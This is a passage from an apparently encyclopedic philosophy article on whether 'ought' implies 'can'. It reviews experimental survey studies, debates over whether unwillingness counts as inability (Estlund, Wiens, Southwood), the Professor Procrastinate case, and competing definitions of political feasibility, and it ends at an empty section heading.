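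Buckwalter and Turri got a different result for blame. In an experiment with 79 participants, 85% of one group said Walter was obligated but unable to go. The other group had the same four-way choice about whether he was blameworthy, and 97% said he was unable and not blameworthy. Buckwalter and Turri suggested that ordinary morality may accept "blame implies can" while rejecting "ought implies can". People who want to excuse someone for breaking a rule sometimes deny that he broke it, and they think philosophers may similarly have denied an obligation because they wanted to excuse the person who could not meet it.

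### The same stories with different questions

Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa (2017), in *Does ought imply can?*, doubted that these participants had rejected the principle. Walter makes a promise and then has an accident, so someone could choose "Obligated, but not able" to mean that he was obligated until the accident. Participants may also have taken the instruction to pick the option that best applies as a test of reading comprehension.

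Kurthy and colleagues checked this with 123 participants, again on Mechanical Turk. With the original options, 88% said that Walter was obligated but not able to go. A second group saw options that joined the two statements with "even if" and "because". Only 5% said that Walter was obligated even if he was unable to go, and 88% said that he was not obligated because he was unable. A third group saw options that used "but" and "and" again, with the inability stated first, and 47.5% said that Walter was unable but obligated. The order of the two statements should not matter if people are reporting a settled view about whether someone can still be obligated to do what they are unable to do.

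In a study with 43 participants, people who had answered that Walter was "obligated" but not able to go were asked what they meant. Of the 31 who also accepted that he was literally unable to go, 23 said they did not mean that he was still obligated after the accident. One of them explained that Walter "WAS obligated, but cannot physically do it".

Kurthy and colleagues then rewrote four of the stories to make the inability clearer. They asked first whether the character was literally unable to act, told participants that there was no correct answer about the obligation, and offered just two options, typically that the character was still obligated even if unable, or was not obligated because unable. Far fewer participants attributed an obligation:

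| Story | Obligated but unable, original questions | Still obligated, revised questions |
|---|---|---|
| Walter has promised a lift and has a car accident | 80% | 1% |
| A playground safety worker is paralysed near broken glass | 98% ("ought"), 88% ("duty") | 14% |
| A lifeguard can reach only one of two drowning swimmers | 93% | 21% |
| A man is suddenly paralysed while a girl drowns | 88% | 27% |

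The phrase "because he is unable to do so" in the revised questions might have pushed people towards denying the obligation by giving them a reason to. Kurthy and colleagues tested this in the playground story by removing the clauses about inability for half of the 86 participants. The share who denied the obligation was similar, at 84% without the clauses and 88% with them.

They also asked participants to explain their answers. Many who said the lifeguard was still obligated to rescue both swimmers wrote that she should at least try, which she could do. Several who thought the paralysed man was obligated to save the girl took his paralysis for fear and wrote that he should overcome it. Others wrote that it was the playground worker's job. Richard Feldman has argued that some obligations come with a role, so incompetent teachers ought to explain things clearly even if they can't. Kurthy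 and colleagues reply that these participants may have been describing what the job normally requires, not what this worker was obligated to do while paralysed.

These are reasonable readings, but Kurthy and colleagues did not look as hard for misunderstandings among the people who denied the obligation. One participant compared Walter's situation to how "a soldier is excused from duty when injured". That could mean that the soldier has no duty, or that he has one and a good excuse for not doing it. Some people who denied the obligation may therefore have meant only that Walter had an excuse, as Buckwalter and Turri's explanation would predict. Kurthy and colleagues accept this possibility.

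Their main explanation also does not fit the man whose legs had been paralysed since birth. He had no earlier period of ability that participants could have had in mind, yet 95% said he ought to save the girl. In a follow-up, 85% said he had a duty to do so. Perhaps participants only wanted to show that they knew a drowning child normally creates a duty to help. The revised version of this story used a sudden paralysis, so it doesn't settle whether that explains the answers about a man paralysed since birth.

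### Inability that is the agent's own fault

In all these stories, the character could not help being unable to act. In Sinnott-Armstrong's case, by contrast, Adams became unable to act by choosing to go to the cinema. In *Blame, Not Ability, Impacts Moral "Ought" Judgments for Impossible Actions*, Chituc, Henne, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2016) examined whether this difference affects people's judgments about what someone ought to do.

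In their first experiment, Adams has promised to meet Brown for lunch at noon at a place half an hour's drive away. In one version he leaves at 11.30 and his car breaks down. In the other he decides he doesn't want to have lunch with Brown and stays at home until 11.45. Participants read both versions and rated, from −50 to 50, how much they agreed that at 11.45 Adams still ought to keep the noon appointment. 68% disagreed when the car had broken down, while 60% agreed when Adams had stayed at home on purpose.

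This is the best survey evidence for the critics. The statement is about a time after Adams has become unable to keep his promise, and the word "still" makes it less likely that participants were thinking of an earlier obligation. One participant wrote that Adams "won't be ABLE to but he still OUGHT to".

The second experiment had 195 participants, who read another story in which Adams's car breaks down. They rated whether he ought to keep his promise, whether he could and whether he was to blame. Their "ought" ratings correlated with their ratings of blame but not with their ratings of ability, even after the researchers excluded 29 people who thought Adams could keep his promise. Chituc and colleagues inferred that judgements about what someone ought to do depend on blame rather than ability.

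The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than it may seem. Excluding everyone who thinks Adams can keep his promise leaves ratings of ability that differ only in how strongly people disagree that he can. The principle does not predict that people who strongly disagree will deny the obligation more firmly than people who merely disagree. Kurthy and colleagues also reanalysed the third experiment and found a correlation of 0.32 between "ought" and ability among people who denied that the agent could act. The correlation between "ought" and blame was 0.40.

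That third experiment varied whether the agent was to blame for his inability and whether he had promised to do something or only expressed a desire to do it. Participants said he ought to do what he could not do only when he had made a promise and was to blame for being unable to keep it. This fits both the view that "ought" can express criticism of someone who has broken a commitment and Sinnott-Armstrong's view that the obligation survives.

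*An Analysis of Recent Empirical Data on 'Ought' Implies 'Can'* (Cohen 2018) describes a study in which Michael Hannon tried to separate these two interpretations. Hannon repeated the story in which Adams stays at home, and 70% of participants agreed with the statement about 11.45. He then asked them to choose a more exact description of their view. Of those who had agreed, 58% chose the description that Adams ought to have met Brown, because he should have left earlier. The alternatives were that he was still obligated to do what was now impossible, or that neither description was adequate. So at most 42% of those who had agreed, or about 29% of the whole sample, chose the description that contradicts the principle.

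Cohen takes this as support for the principle, and adds that people who want to blame someone tend to look for ways to justify it. Participants may have agreed that Adams "ought" to meet Brown because this let them say that he had failed to do something he could have done. Hannon's descriptions may also have influenced the answers, because "obligated to do what is now impossible" sounds paradoxical, while nearly everyone would accept that Adams "should have left earlier". Still, considerably fewer people seem to reject the principle once they have another way to criticise him.

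### Which words make the difference

The choice between "ought", "duty" and "obligated" seems to matter little. In the revised story about Walter, Kurthy and colleagues used each term with a different group, and 98% to 100% of each group denied that he had to go. Buckwalter and Turri found that participants attributed obligations at high rates with all three terms. Results change much more with wording that tells participants which time or kind of requirement to consider.

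Moti Mizrahi's study shows how hard it can be to specify which time participants are judging. In the study, a professor promises to see a student during office hours but gets locked in a classroom. Participants rated statements that began "Taking into consideration all the facts about this case" on a scale from 1 to 5. The statement that the professor ought to keep his promise averaged 3.64, and the statement that he can averaged 2.03. Mizrahi concluded that philosophers cannot simply assume that ought implies can. Cohen objects that "all the facts" include what happened before the professor got locked in, when he could still have kept the promise.

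Buckwalter and Turri also compared moral with legal obligation. When the man could not save the girl, 78% said that he was morally obligated but unable, whereas 74% said that he was unable and not legally obligated. Participants thus distinguished between the two kinds of obligation, but the legal result is only weak evidence that people think legal obligation depends on ability. Even when the man could save her, 61% said that he had no legal obligation, so many participants probably thought that the law does not require rescue at all.

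The questions about blame are easier to understand because Walter was never blameworthy in the story, so nobody could call him blameworthy by thinking of an earlier time. He did, however, have an obligation before his accident. This difference could explain why the same four-way format produced such different answers about obligation and blame, even if most participants believed that inability cancels both.

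Turri, in *How “ought” exceeds but implies “can”* (2017), proposed that statements about what someone ought to do both describe her responsibilities and encourage her to fulfil them. A responsibility can exceed someone's ability, but it is not worthwhile to encourage her to do what she can't. Turri reports two experiments that support this theory, and a third on how context affects which of these functions people have in mind. His theory would explain why small changes of wording can reverse the results. It also resembles Sinnott-Armstrong's distinction between advice and complaint, although Turri claims that responsibilities can outlast ability even when nobody is to blame.

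### From what people say to what is true

Henne, Chituc and colleagues (*An Empirical Refutation of ‘Ought’ Implies ‘Can’*, 2016) explain how surveys could count against the principle. If being a bachelor conceptually entails being male, competent speakers who know that Pat is not male should deny that Pat is a bachelor. Likewise, if "ought" conceptually entails "can", competent speakers who know that Adams cannot meet Brown should deny that he ought to. Most participants did not deny that he ought to when he was to blame for being unable to. Henne and colleagues conclude that the principle is not a conceptual truth, and they find it difficult to see why else it would be true. Semler and Henne (*Recent experimental work on “ought” implies “can”*, 2019) reviewed the later literature and also found evidence against a conceptual entailment or a presupposition.

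Vranas and Zimmerman hold that a conceptual truth may be hard to recognise, so they can accept that many people's answers contradict it. People's mistakes in arithmetic likewise do not refute arithmetic. But a defender who gives this reply must rely on arguments for the principle and can no longer cite how obvious it sounds.

A defender could instead say that philosophers use a more refined "ought" than ordinary speakers do. Henne and colleagues answer that philosophers rarely describe such a concept and usually claim to be discussing the ordinary one. If philosophers adopted a special concept, they would have to explain how it bears on the questions other people ask about their obligations. This demand is fair, but it seems possible to meet. Someone deciding what to do next has a use for an "ought" that applies only to what she can do, even if she also uses the word in other ways.

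The results that favour the principle have limits as well. Kurthy and colleagues note that their findings are compatible with Sinnott-Armstrong's theory, because nothing in a story about an unavoidable accident would cancel the implicature. Henne and colleagues suggest another explanation, using the example of Brit, who has promised to meet a friend for a beer but has a car accident on the way. Most people would withdraw the claim that she ought to meet him, but perhaps only because the accident was not her fault. Only cases like Adams's, where the inability is the person's own fault, can test these explanations against the claim that inability itself cancels the obligation.

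Cohen objects to the idea that people still have an obligation when they are to blame for being unable to fulfill it. He argues that, on this view, a lifeguard who is to blame for being unable to save a child is still obligated to save the child an hour after the child has drowned. Critics can avoid this implication by saying, as they do about the debtor, that the obligation ends when its deadline passes.

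Buckwalter and Turri, like Kurthy and colleagues, studied only residents of the United States, nearly all of them native English speakers, so their findings are evidence about how Americans use a few English words. Even a unanimous result would not bear on some of the arguments for the principle. Henne and colleagues acknowledge that Streumer's argument from deliberation does not rely on conceptual entailment. They think it fails for other reasons, which no survey about Adams or Walter could establish.

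## Whether unwillingness counts as inability

A debtor without money and a man with paralysed legs would fail however hard they tried. More often, people fail because they do not try or because they give up. Some of them say sincerely that they cannot bring themselves to do what others ask. If that is a kind of inability, the principle that ought implies can cancels far more obligations than the examples so far suggest.

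Southwood, in *Does “Ought” Imply “Feasible”?*, raises the problem with an imaginary country called Pecunia. A progressive tax would make the poor there modestly better off if the middle-class majority kept working as hard for less money, but most of them cannot bring themselves to do so. Southwood expects many people to have two reactions to the claim that the Pecunians ought to tax themselves to help their poor. The claim seems unworldly, because it asks the Pecunians to act like people they are not. But it also seems far too lenient to say that they do nothing wrong, when only their attachment to money stops them.

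If "ought" has only one relevant meaning, one of these reactions must be a mistake. David Estlund would reject the first, and David Wiens would reject the second in at least some cases, while Southwood tries to keep both.

### Selfish Bill

Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, grants for the sake of argument that people are obligated to do only what they can do. But he denies that people are unable to do something just because they cannot bring themselves to do it. He relies on the conditional analysis of ability, under which someone can do something when she would tend to succeed if she tried and did not give up, even if she is certain never to try. Estlund imagines Joe, who cares so little about his neighbour that he will never try to help her. Joe can still help her, because he would tend to succeed if he tried.

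Estlund's best-known example is Bill, who dumps his rubbish by the road because this is easier than wrapping it and leaving it at the kerb. Bill says that he does not have to stop, because he is so selfish that he cannot thoroughly will it, though he wishes he had more willpower. Estlund thinks this plea obviously fails, and he sees no reason to change the verdict if everyone turns out to be like Bill. If Bill's selfishness does not release him from a requirement, it is hard to see why learning that everyone else shares it would.

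This matters for political philosophy because of what Estlund calls the human nature constraint, which holds that a political theory is false if it makes demands that people will never meet because of motives built into human nature. Critics have long made this objection to socialism, and socialists have often replied that human nature is not so selfish. Estlund is willing to suppose that it is, and asks why that should count against the theory rather than against the people. He points out that some men cannot stand to be at a business meeting with a woman. Someone arranging a meeting may have to take account of this, but the men still ought to attend without discriminating. Excluding women would be unjust even if their aversion were part of male nature.

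Estlund's main political example comes from Joseph Carens, who imagined an economy in which people try to earn as much as they can before tax, even though the state then redistributes the money so that everyone has the same income. Perhaps people could not bring themselves to work on these terms, however they were raised. Introducing the scheme might then be a disaster, and Estlund says that a proposal for new institutions is worthless if it ignores how people will behave. But he distinguishes the proposal from the principle that a society ought to both introduce the scheme and comply with it, and a prediction that people will not comply refutes only the proposal.

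Threats and incentives can often overcome unwillingness, though in some cases only oppressive ones would work. Estlund's example is cutting off thieves' hands. A society should not do this even if it would end theft, but that does not make theft permissible. So the lack of any acceptable way to make people do something does not show that they have no duty to do it.

The verdict on Bill is persuasive, but it supports Estlund's view of ability only indirectly. People say "I can't" when fear or revulsion stops them. Estlund asks readers not to take such remarks literally too quickly, because if they are true and ought implies can, the requirement disappears. He is using the moral judgement that Bill still has to stop as evidence about what Bill can do. Kant reasoned in the same direction about the man threatened with death. This is reasonable if the moral judgement is more secure than the claim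 about ability, as it seems to be in Bill's case. The moral judgement is less secure in the case of a parent who cannot bring herself to hand over her baby to be raised by the community, as Plato's theory of justice would demand.

### Phobias, compulsions and limits of intelligence

Bill has no phobia, compulsion or illness. As Wiens notes in *Motivational Limitations on the Demands of Justice* (2015), Estlund grants that these conditions can cancel a requirement. The lifeguard who is too frightened to enter the water might therefore have no obligation to rescue the swimmer, if her fear is severe enough.

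It is not obvious how Estlund can explain this exception. By his definition the lifeguard is able to save the swimmer, so something other than the principle that ought implies can must release her. He does say that people's inabilities to muster the will are open to moral assessment, and that only some are objectionable. Selfishness is objectionable and a phobia usually isn't, which would separate Bill from the lifeguard. But the dispute would then be about which motives people should answer for rather than what they can do. Many people would also fall in between, such as someone whose laziness is partly exhaustion.

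In *Utopophobia* (2020), Estlund again argues that theories of justice should not be adjusted to fit the limits of human motivation. *Which Limitations Block Requirements?* objects that he does not say the same about the limits of human intelligence. A theory that ignored both would be so unrealistic that nobody would recognise it as a theory of justice, but if a theory has to respect both, Estlund is wrong, so he needs a principled difference between them. An obvious candidate is that perseverance can overcome selfishness but cannot enable someone to do a calculation that is beyond her. The paper replies that people can fail to overcome either kind of limit however long they persevere. This seems right about some motives, such as an addict's, but Estlund already makes an exception for addiction. The objection is more serious if ordinary selfishness can be just as hard to overcome.

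### Justice that nobody can achieve

Estlund accepts that ought implies can and argues about what people can do. G. A. Cohen instead argued in *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008) that the most basic principles of justice do not depend on any facts, including facts about what is feasible. These principles concern "not what we should do but what we should think", in a phrase of his that Wiens quotes. Cohen left guidance about what to do to other rules, which do take facts into account. Anca Gheaus (2013) also denies that feasibility limits justice. Southwood associates her with the idea that some claims of justice concern what ought to be the case, whether or not anyone can bring it about.

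John Rawls wrote that a society must reform or abolish its laws and institutions if they are unjust. Cohen disagreed, because powerful people may block a just distribution, and then it is better to settle for an unjust one. He could therefore say that Pecunia is an unjust country, even if its government is right not to introduce the tax.

Wiens finds this a puzzling answer to people who say that feasibility limits the demands of justice. Few philosophers have thought that something has to be possible in order to be good. "Ought implies can" is a claim about what people have to do. On Wiens's reading, Cohen's principles are only about which states of affairs are just or better than others. Both sides could then agree that an equal Pecunia would be more just and still disagree about whether its citizens act wrongly by not creating it.

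Other philosophers think that justice does make demands on states, and that it can demand the infeasible, but that a state ought to do something all things considered only if it is feasible. In *Feasibility as a constraint on ‘ought all-things-considered’*, Southwood finds this view suggested in Cohen, Estlund, and what Carens says about open borders. Carens thinks justice requires open borders but does not recommend them to presidents or prime ministers.

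Southwood argues that two claims conflict. One is that a state ought to do what justice demands unless something weightier opposes it, and the other is that a state ought to do only what is feasible. Suppose justice requires Australia to eradicate all social hierarchies. This is infeasible, because a more powerful country would invade if Australia tried. It would also involve destroying the Great Barrier Reef, which would be bad enough to outweigh the demand of justice. Now suppose the reef is no longer at risk but nothing else changes. By the first claim, Australia now ought, all things considered, to eradicate its hierarchies. By the second, doing so must have become feasible, even though the other country would still invade. Southwood calls this "utterly bizarre", since the safety of the reef has nothing to do with the invasion.

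The natural reply is that a demand of justice settles what a state ought to do only if nothing outweighs it and the state can meet it. Southwood considers weakening the link between justice and the all-things-considered ought, but thinks none of the available replies works. This one may still appeal to critics of utopian politics, who already think that infeasibility stops a demand from settling what a state ought to do. But they have to explain why it does, because a policy's infeasibility is not obviously a reason against it in the same sense that its destroying a reef would be.

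### Motives that survive an honest effort

Wiens claims that only some selfish motives limit what justice can demand. He excludes motives that are passing or that people have cultivated. He considers a theory that requires doctors and janitors to work as well as they can for the same income. Training as a doctor takes more time and effort and brings more stress, so many people with the necessary skills might be unwilling to do it without higher pay. Wiens thinks their unwillingness can cancel the requirement if they try in good faith to overcome it and fail.

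He starts from Estlund's own definition of ability, which he considers ambiguous. We can see the difficulty by changing Bill's story. Suppose Bill agrees that he ought to stop dumping, asks his neighbours to remind him, and sets out for the tip every Saturday, but always turns back. It may still be true that he would succeed if he did not give up, but he has been trying not to give up and has failed. A definition that assumes perseverance will count him as able to stop no matter how often he turns back. Many people would judge this Bill less harshly than the original one, who only wishes he had more willpower, but they might be excusing him rather than denying that he ought to stop.

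Wiens also draws a stronger conclusion, that justice can demand only what people are sufficiently likely to be motivated to do. On its own, this would be alarming, because a society could reduce what justice demands of it by becoming more bigoted. The good-faith condition is meant to prevent that. Pecunians who have never tried to work hard for less money would not meet it, but they might if they had accepted the tax for several years, sincerely tried to keep up their work, and found that they could not.

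Estlund (2015) replied that his main aim had been to refute the human nature constraint, which takes only one counterexample. If the original Bill still has to stop dumping, the constraint is false as a general rule, whatever we say about a Bill who has struggled for years. But the case of one selfish man cannot show that motives never limit obligations. The two philosophers disagree most clearly about people who, unlike the original Bill, have tried hard to change.

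Holly Lawford-Smith defines feasibility by how likely an agent is to succeed if they try, so an agent's unwillingness to try does not affect feasibility. She argues that philosophers should not let people off just because they will not do something. Wiens objects that this assumes the answer, since the dispute is about whether some kinds of unwillingness should let people off. His objection seems fair if the definition is her only argument, but she could also appeal to cases like Bill's, as Estlund does.

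Pablo Gilabert is closer to Wiens. According to Southwood, Gilabert holds that being able to do something includes being able to bring oneself to do it. On this view, it would be false that the Pecunians ought to accept the tax now, though an equal Pecunia might still be better. Gilabert also thinks that people can have duties to expand what they are able to do over time, which might include changing their motives. Wiens doubts that this settles the matter. Someone unwilling to give more to charity might become more generous through a series of steps, but she may be unwilling to take those steps too. Whether she has a duty to take them then depends on whether that second unwillingness counts as inability.

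### Why advice and evaluation do not explain both reactions

Southwood thinks both reactions to Pecunia are correct because they involve different senses of "ought". In this argument, he uses "feasible" to mean what people can bring themselves to do, which takes more than ability. A person must also be capable of deciding to act because she believes she ought to, of trying once she has decided, and of not giving up.

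He describes people who lack each of these capacities. A victim of domestic violence may have friends who would help her leave, and know that she ought to, but be incapable of deciding to. A man may decide to walk on to a glass-bottomed bridge to resuscitate a colleague, but be too afraid of heights to take a step. A referee may sit down every morning to review a paper, as he agreed to, but be incapable of resisting the crossword he does instead. All three would succeed if they tried and did not give up, so in Estlund's sense they are able to act.

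Southwood then distinguishes senses of "ought" by the practices they serve, such as giving advice, evaluating, deliberating and criticising. Each practice has an aim, and an ought claim is true in the relevant sense only if it is fit for use in pursuing that aim. He compares this to roofing, where tiles are fit for use and cardboard is not, because a roof has to give lasting protection from the weather. Mark Schroeder's example of Luckless Larry shows how the same sentence can be fit for one practice and unfit for another. Larry has lost his family, his job and his health, so if there is any justice in the world, he ought to win the lottery. This seems true as an evaluation but is useless as advice, because he cannot win by following it.

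Many political philosophers, including Gilabert, use this pair of practices to explain the two reactions to Pecunia. On their view, the demand is false as a prescription (roughly, advice or an instruction) because telling people to do what they cannot bring themselves to do is pointless, but the demand may still be true as an evaluation. Southwood rejects both parts of this explanation.

The purpose of a prescription is to get people to act by heeding it. Suppose Bill will never stop dumping if left to himself, because his belief that he ought to stop does not motivate him. He would stop if the right person told him to, so the prescription can serve its purpose even though he cannot bring himself to stop. A prescriptive ought can therefore be true even when what it demands is infeasible. This conclusion depends heavily on Southwood's definition of "feasible", because most people would probably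 say that a man who would stop if his neighbour asked him could bring himself to stop. And if nobody's advice would get the Pecunians to act, the prescriptive ought may be false in their case.

Southwood's objection to the evaluative ought is more convincing. Its defenders have to explain why the Pecunians seem to be doing something wrong. On one version, it ought to be the case that they help the poor, but then their failure is regrettable, like Larry's bad luck, but not wrong. On Gilabert's version, they ought to help if it is feasible, and since it isn't, they do no actual wrong. On a third version, they ought to be less selfish people. This is a criticism of their characters, but Southwood thinks that their conduct is wrong too.

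### Deliberating and holding to account

Southwood's own explanation of the first reaction relies on the deliberative ought, which an agent uses to settle what to do. Deliberation aims to determine how one will act by deciding how to act. Someone wondering whether to pat a kangaroo in her front yard wants her decision to settle whether she pats it. The kangaroo may hop away or she may change her mind, but if she had no interest in acting on her decision, she would not be deliberating.

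An ought claim can serve this aim only if the agent could perform the action by deciding to. A man who cannot play "Chopsticks" has no use for the claim that he ought to play a difficult piece by Ravel this evening. A poor parent incapable of deciding to give up her child for adoption cannot use the claim that she ought to. The same is true of a man who could save his drowning friend but whose terror of sharks makes him incapable of trying. The capacities an agent needs to use an ought claim are those that make an action feasible in Southwood's sense, so the deliberative ought implies feasibility. The Pecunians therefore have no deliberative obligation to help the poor through progressive taxation.

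The second reaction involves what Southwood calls the hypological ought, which people use in holding agents to account. He concludes that criticism aims to hold people accountable, which does not require that they can bring themselves to comply. If it aimed instead to get people to act, Bill would have no obligation to stop dumping rubbish if he were so selfish that even the prospect of criticism could not move him, and that seems mistaken. Bill may still be able to respond to criticism by compensating his neighbours or enrolling in a class for people who dump rubbish. In the hypological sense, both Bill and the Pecunians ought to act differently, and they do wrong if they don't.

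Southwood leaves open whether accountability has two further conditions. The agent may have to be capable of recognising and responding to criticism, and there may have to be an earlier time when she could have taken steps that would now let her bring herself to act. If the second condition holds, Pecunians who chose to become greedy would be accountable, but those raised from infancy to care only about money might not be.

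### Objections to separating the two

The deliberative ought seems to give Bill a convenient argument. He can reason that he is unlikely to decide to stop dumping even if he believes he ought to, so stopping is infeasible, and therefore it is not the case that he ought to stop. Southwood accepts that Bill could discover a truth about the deliberative ought this way. He denies that Bill could discover that he does nothing wrong, because the hypological ought still applies. He also says that a principle may be true without being appropriate to use while deliberating, as some consequentialists say about consequentialism. He mentions the possibility, which he calls Kantian, that people should deliberate without considering their beliefs about what is feasible. But the deliberative ought is supposed to be the one people use to settle what to do, so it is uncomfortable to say that its truth depends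 on a fact about Bill that he perhaps ought to ignore.

A second objection is that nobody can deliberate for someone else, so the deliberative ought cannot explain what outsiders think about Pecunia. Southwood answers that a neighbour can judge whether a claim is fit for Bill to use in his deliberation, even though she cannot use it herself. This seems right, since people often judge whether someone else's options are worth choosing.

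Bradley agrees that the deliberative ought implies "can", but disagrees about the hypological ought, which concerns blame. He thinks it also implies "can", unless the agent is to blame for the inability. The student who went to the cinema is to blame for having no paper to hand in, so in this sense she still ought to hand one in. A kleptomaniac who cannot help stealing, through no fault of his own, has an excuse, so Bradley thinks "he ought not to steal" is true only as a statement of an ideal.

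Bradley discusses what people can do, while Southwood discusses what they can bring themselves to do, so they may not be contradicting each other. If Bradley's condition extends to motives, it threatens Estlund's step from Bill to humanity. One selfish man may be to blame for letting himself become so selfish. But if selfishness were part of human nature, nobody would be to blame for having it, and on this view nobody would be accountable for failing to overcome it. Estlund would have to say that people can be accountable for acting on a bad motive even if they are not to blame for having it. That is plausible about cruelty, which people condemn without first asking where it came from.

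Distinguishing several senses of "ought" may also make real disagreements look merely verbal. If one Pecunian says that the country ought to adopt the tax and another denies it, each may be right in a different sense, yet they seem to disagree. Southwood counts it as an advantage that neither need be wrong. Bradley, whose theory faces the same problem, offers several replies. Sometimes people are talking past each other, and sometimes they agree about the facts but prefer different courses of action. They may also disagree about which sense of "ought" the conversation should use, and the choice can matter a lot, for example to someone who faces punishment.

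The last reply fits political arguments well. A government that talks only about what it can bring itself to do is trying to keep the conversation on deliberation, while its critics want to discuss accountability. But Southwood's theory doesn't determine which they should discuss. He also assumes that "ought" has several senses. He offers no separate argument for this, but he takes the theory's success in explaining both reactions as some evidence for it, which will be weak evidence for anyone who has only one of the reactions.

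### Professor Procrastinate

A further problem arises when people can predict their own unwillingness. In an example from Jackson and Pargetter's 1986 article, Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has time to write the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it. If he declines, someone less expert will write it. The best outcome would be for him to accept and write the review, and the worst would be for him to accept and not write it. Only his own procrastination would stop him from writing it.

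Actualists say that the professor should decline, because what someone ought to do depends on what would actually happen if she took each of her options. If he accepts, there will be no review, and if he declines, there will be an adequate one. Possibilists say that he should accept, because an agent ought to do whatever is part of the best course of action open to her. His best course is to accept and then write the review, which he can do.

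Jackson and Pargetter's actualist answer awkwardly implies that the professor ought to accept and write the review, since this is the best thing he can do, but that he ought not to accept. Many people would infer from "he ought to do A and B" that he ought to do A. Jackson and Pargetter reject this inference, as does Estlund, who argues that even if it is good to have steak and steak sauce, it does not follow that it is good to have steak sauce, because there may be no steak.

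Possibilists can object that the professor is using his own vice as an excuse. He says that he should not accept because he would not do the work, although he could. This sounds rather like Bill's excuse. An actualist can answer that the professor is not excused, because he still ought to accept and write the review, and he fails to do so. Actualists have more trouble explaining cases where a threatened wrong seems to justify a smaller one. Suppose Bill would burn his rubbish next to a school if he did not dump it by the road. Actualism implies that he ought to dump it, even though he could easily take it to the kerb.

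Possibilism also has trouble with cases where someone could act well but is likely to do harm. Southwood discusses Gary Watson's example of a squash player who has just lost and is furious. If she goes over to shake her opponent's hand, she will almost certainly hit him in the face. She could shake his hand politely, so possibilism implies that she should go over. It seems much better for her to leave and cool off, and a friend who knew her well would tell her to.

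As Southwood notes, philosophers have sometimes explained the conflicting reactions to the professor by distinguishing deliberation from criticism. On this view, he should decline when he answers the editor, but the editor may still criticise him for being unwilling to accept and do the work. A possibilist will probably reject this division. While the professor is deliberating, whether he writes the review is up to him, and it seems evasive for him to predict his own laziness as though it were outside his control. An actualist can reply that his choice today does not control what he will do next month, and that the editor needs a review. If he could control it, for example by promising to send a friend a page every day, then according to actualism he should do that and accept.

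The answer also depends on whether the referee is unable to finish the review or merely unwilling. Southwood's referee is incapable of not giving up. If this counts as inability, he can't accept and finish the review, so even a possibilist can tell him to decline. An actualist would tell him to decline in either case. The actualist would also say that he fails to do something he ought to do, but only if he could have finished.

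Estlund uses the professor to explain his distinction between principles and proposals. A society ought to set up Carens's economy and comply with it, but it does not follow that the society ought to set it up if its members will not comply. *Beyond "Ought Implies Feasible"* (Sirsch 2021) similarly argues that different kinds of political theory must take account of different limits on feasibility. In Pecunia, the government can treat the middle class's reluctance as a fact when it decides whether to introduce the tax, because it cannot decide for people how hard they will work. A middle-class voter can predict what her neighbours will do, but when she says that the tax would fail because people like her would work less, she is partly predicting how hard she herself will work, which she could decide.

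## How feasibility is defined and measured

When Southwood called the Pecunians' tax infeasible, he meant that they could not bring themselves to comply with it. Other philosophers define feasibility differently, and a reform can be feasible on one definition and infeasible on another. Most of them start from the rough idea that a state of affairs is feasible if "we could actually bring [it] about" (Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, *Political Feasibility*, 2012).

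Suppose a country's parliament could introduce a land tax. If its members made a serious attempt and did not give up at the first setback, the tax would have a 90% chance of coming into force and lasting. But most of them own land, and there is only a 5% chance that they will make such an attempt. The chance that they will try and succeed is therefore 5% of 90%, or 4.5%.

### Unlikely and infeasible

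The simplest definition is that something is feasible if it is likely enough to happen. Southwood, in *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness* (2022), finds this view in Carens's work on immigration, among other places. On this definition, the land tax is infeasible unless the threshold for "likely enough" is very low.

Brennan and Southwood rejected the definition because of cases like that of a lazy father who will almost certainly stay in bed with the newspaper on Saturday instead of going to his daughter's hockey game. Nothing prevents him from going, and it would not be especially difficult, so it seems wrong to call it infeasible. *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility* (Carey 2025) quotes Estlund's similar example of dancing like a chicken in front of one's boss, which is easy but which hardly anyone will ever do. Brennan and Southwood proposed instead that feasibility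 is "reasonable probability of success conditional upon trying". The father would very probably get to the game if he tried, so going is feasible for him. Someone with no medical training would very probably fail at brain surgery however hard he tried, so the operation is infeasible for him, though he might conceivably make all the right movements by luck.

The land tax is like the hockey game. Suppose the same parliament is certain to try to end tobacco smuggling and has a 4.5% chance of succeeding. Both outcomes are equally unlikely, so a finance minister should not budget for either. But the difference matters a great deal to voters deciding what they can reasonably demand of parliament, because the members would probably get the land tax if they tried, whereas they will probably fail to end smuggling even though they will try. The fact that something will not happen does not entail that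 it is infeasible, since people's choices may be the only reason it will not happen.

### Hard and soft constraints

In *Feasibility*, Stemplowska (2016) quotes two tests from Gilabert and Lawford-Smith. The first is a yes-or-no test, under which an agent can feasibly bring about an outcome only if doing so is compatible with every hard constraint, such as the laws of logic and physics. The second ranks outcomes as more or less feasible by how likely the agent would be to bring them about if she tried, given soft constraints such as culture and institutions.

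Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, turned these tests into formulas. An outcome O passes the yes-or-no test if some agent has an available action A that gives O some chance of occurring, or P(O | A) > 0. Its degree of feasibility is P(O | max A), where max A is the action that gives it the best chance. For example, how feasible it is for someone to break a window depends on how likely it is to break if he throws a brick at it, not if he stares at it.

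Some of her hard constraints are permanent, but others hold only for a time or for particular people. A builder cannot spend more than she could beg, borrow or steal, and someone who speaks one language cannot give a speech in another until she learns it. Soft constraints only make success less likely, and people can weaken them over time.

Lawford-Smith thinks the yes-or-no test is of little use in politics, because a strict version would rule out goals that people ought to pursue and a weak one rules out almost nothing. A woman working alone passes the weak version if she has even a minute chance of picking a whole vineyard before the grapes rot, and so does a fruit-pickers' union. The comparative test shows how much more likely the union is to succeed.

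She counts other people's reluctance as a soft constraint, but not the agent's own. It is therefore highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to let North Koreans leave their country, and not very feasible for Australia to take them in. Similarly, the land tax is 90% feasible for parliament, but only 9% feasible for a single member whose best efforts would raise the chance of a serious attempt from 5% to 10%.

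The effort an action takes does not affect its feasibility either. A man might need all his time and money to stage his wife's favourite opera, but staging it is feasible if he has enough of both. Betting everything on black at a casino takes little effort, but it gives him slightly less than a 50% chance of doubling his money.

In *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, Silva defends this approach against four criticisms, including the claim that the distinction between hard and soft constraints is false.

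### Wiens's frontier

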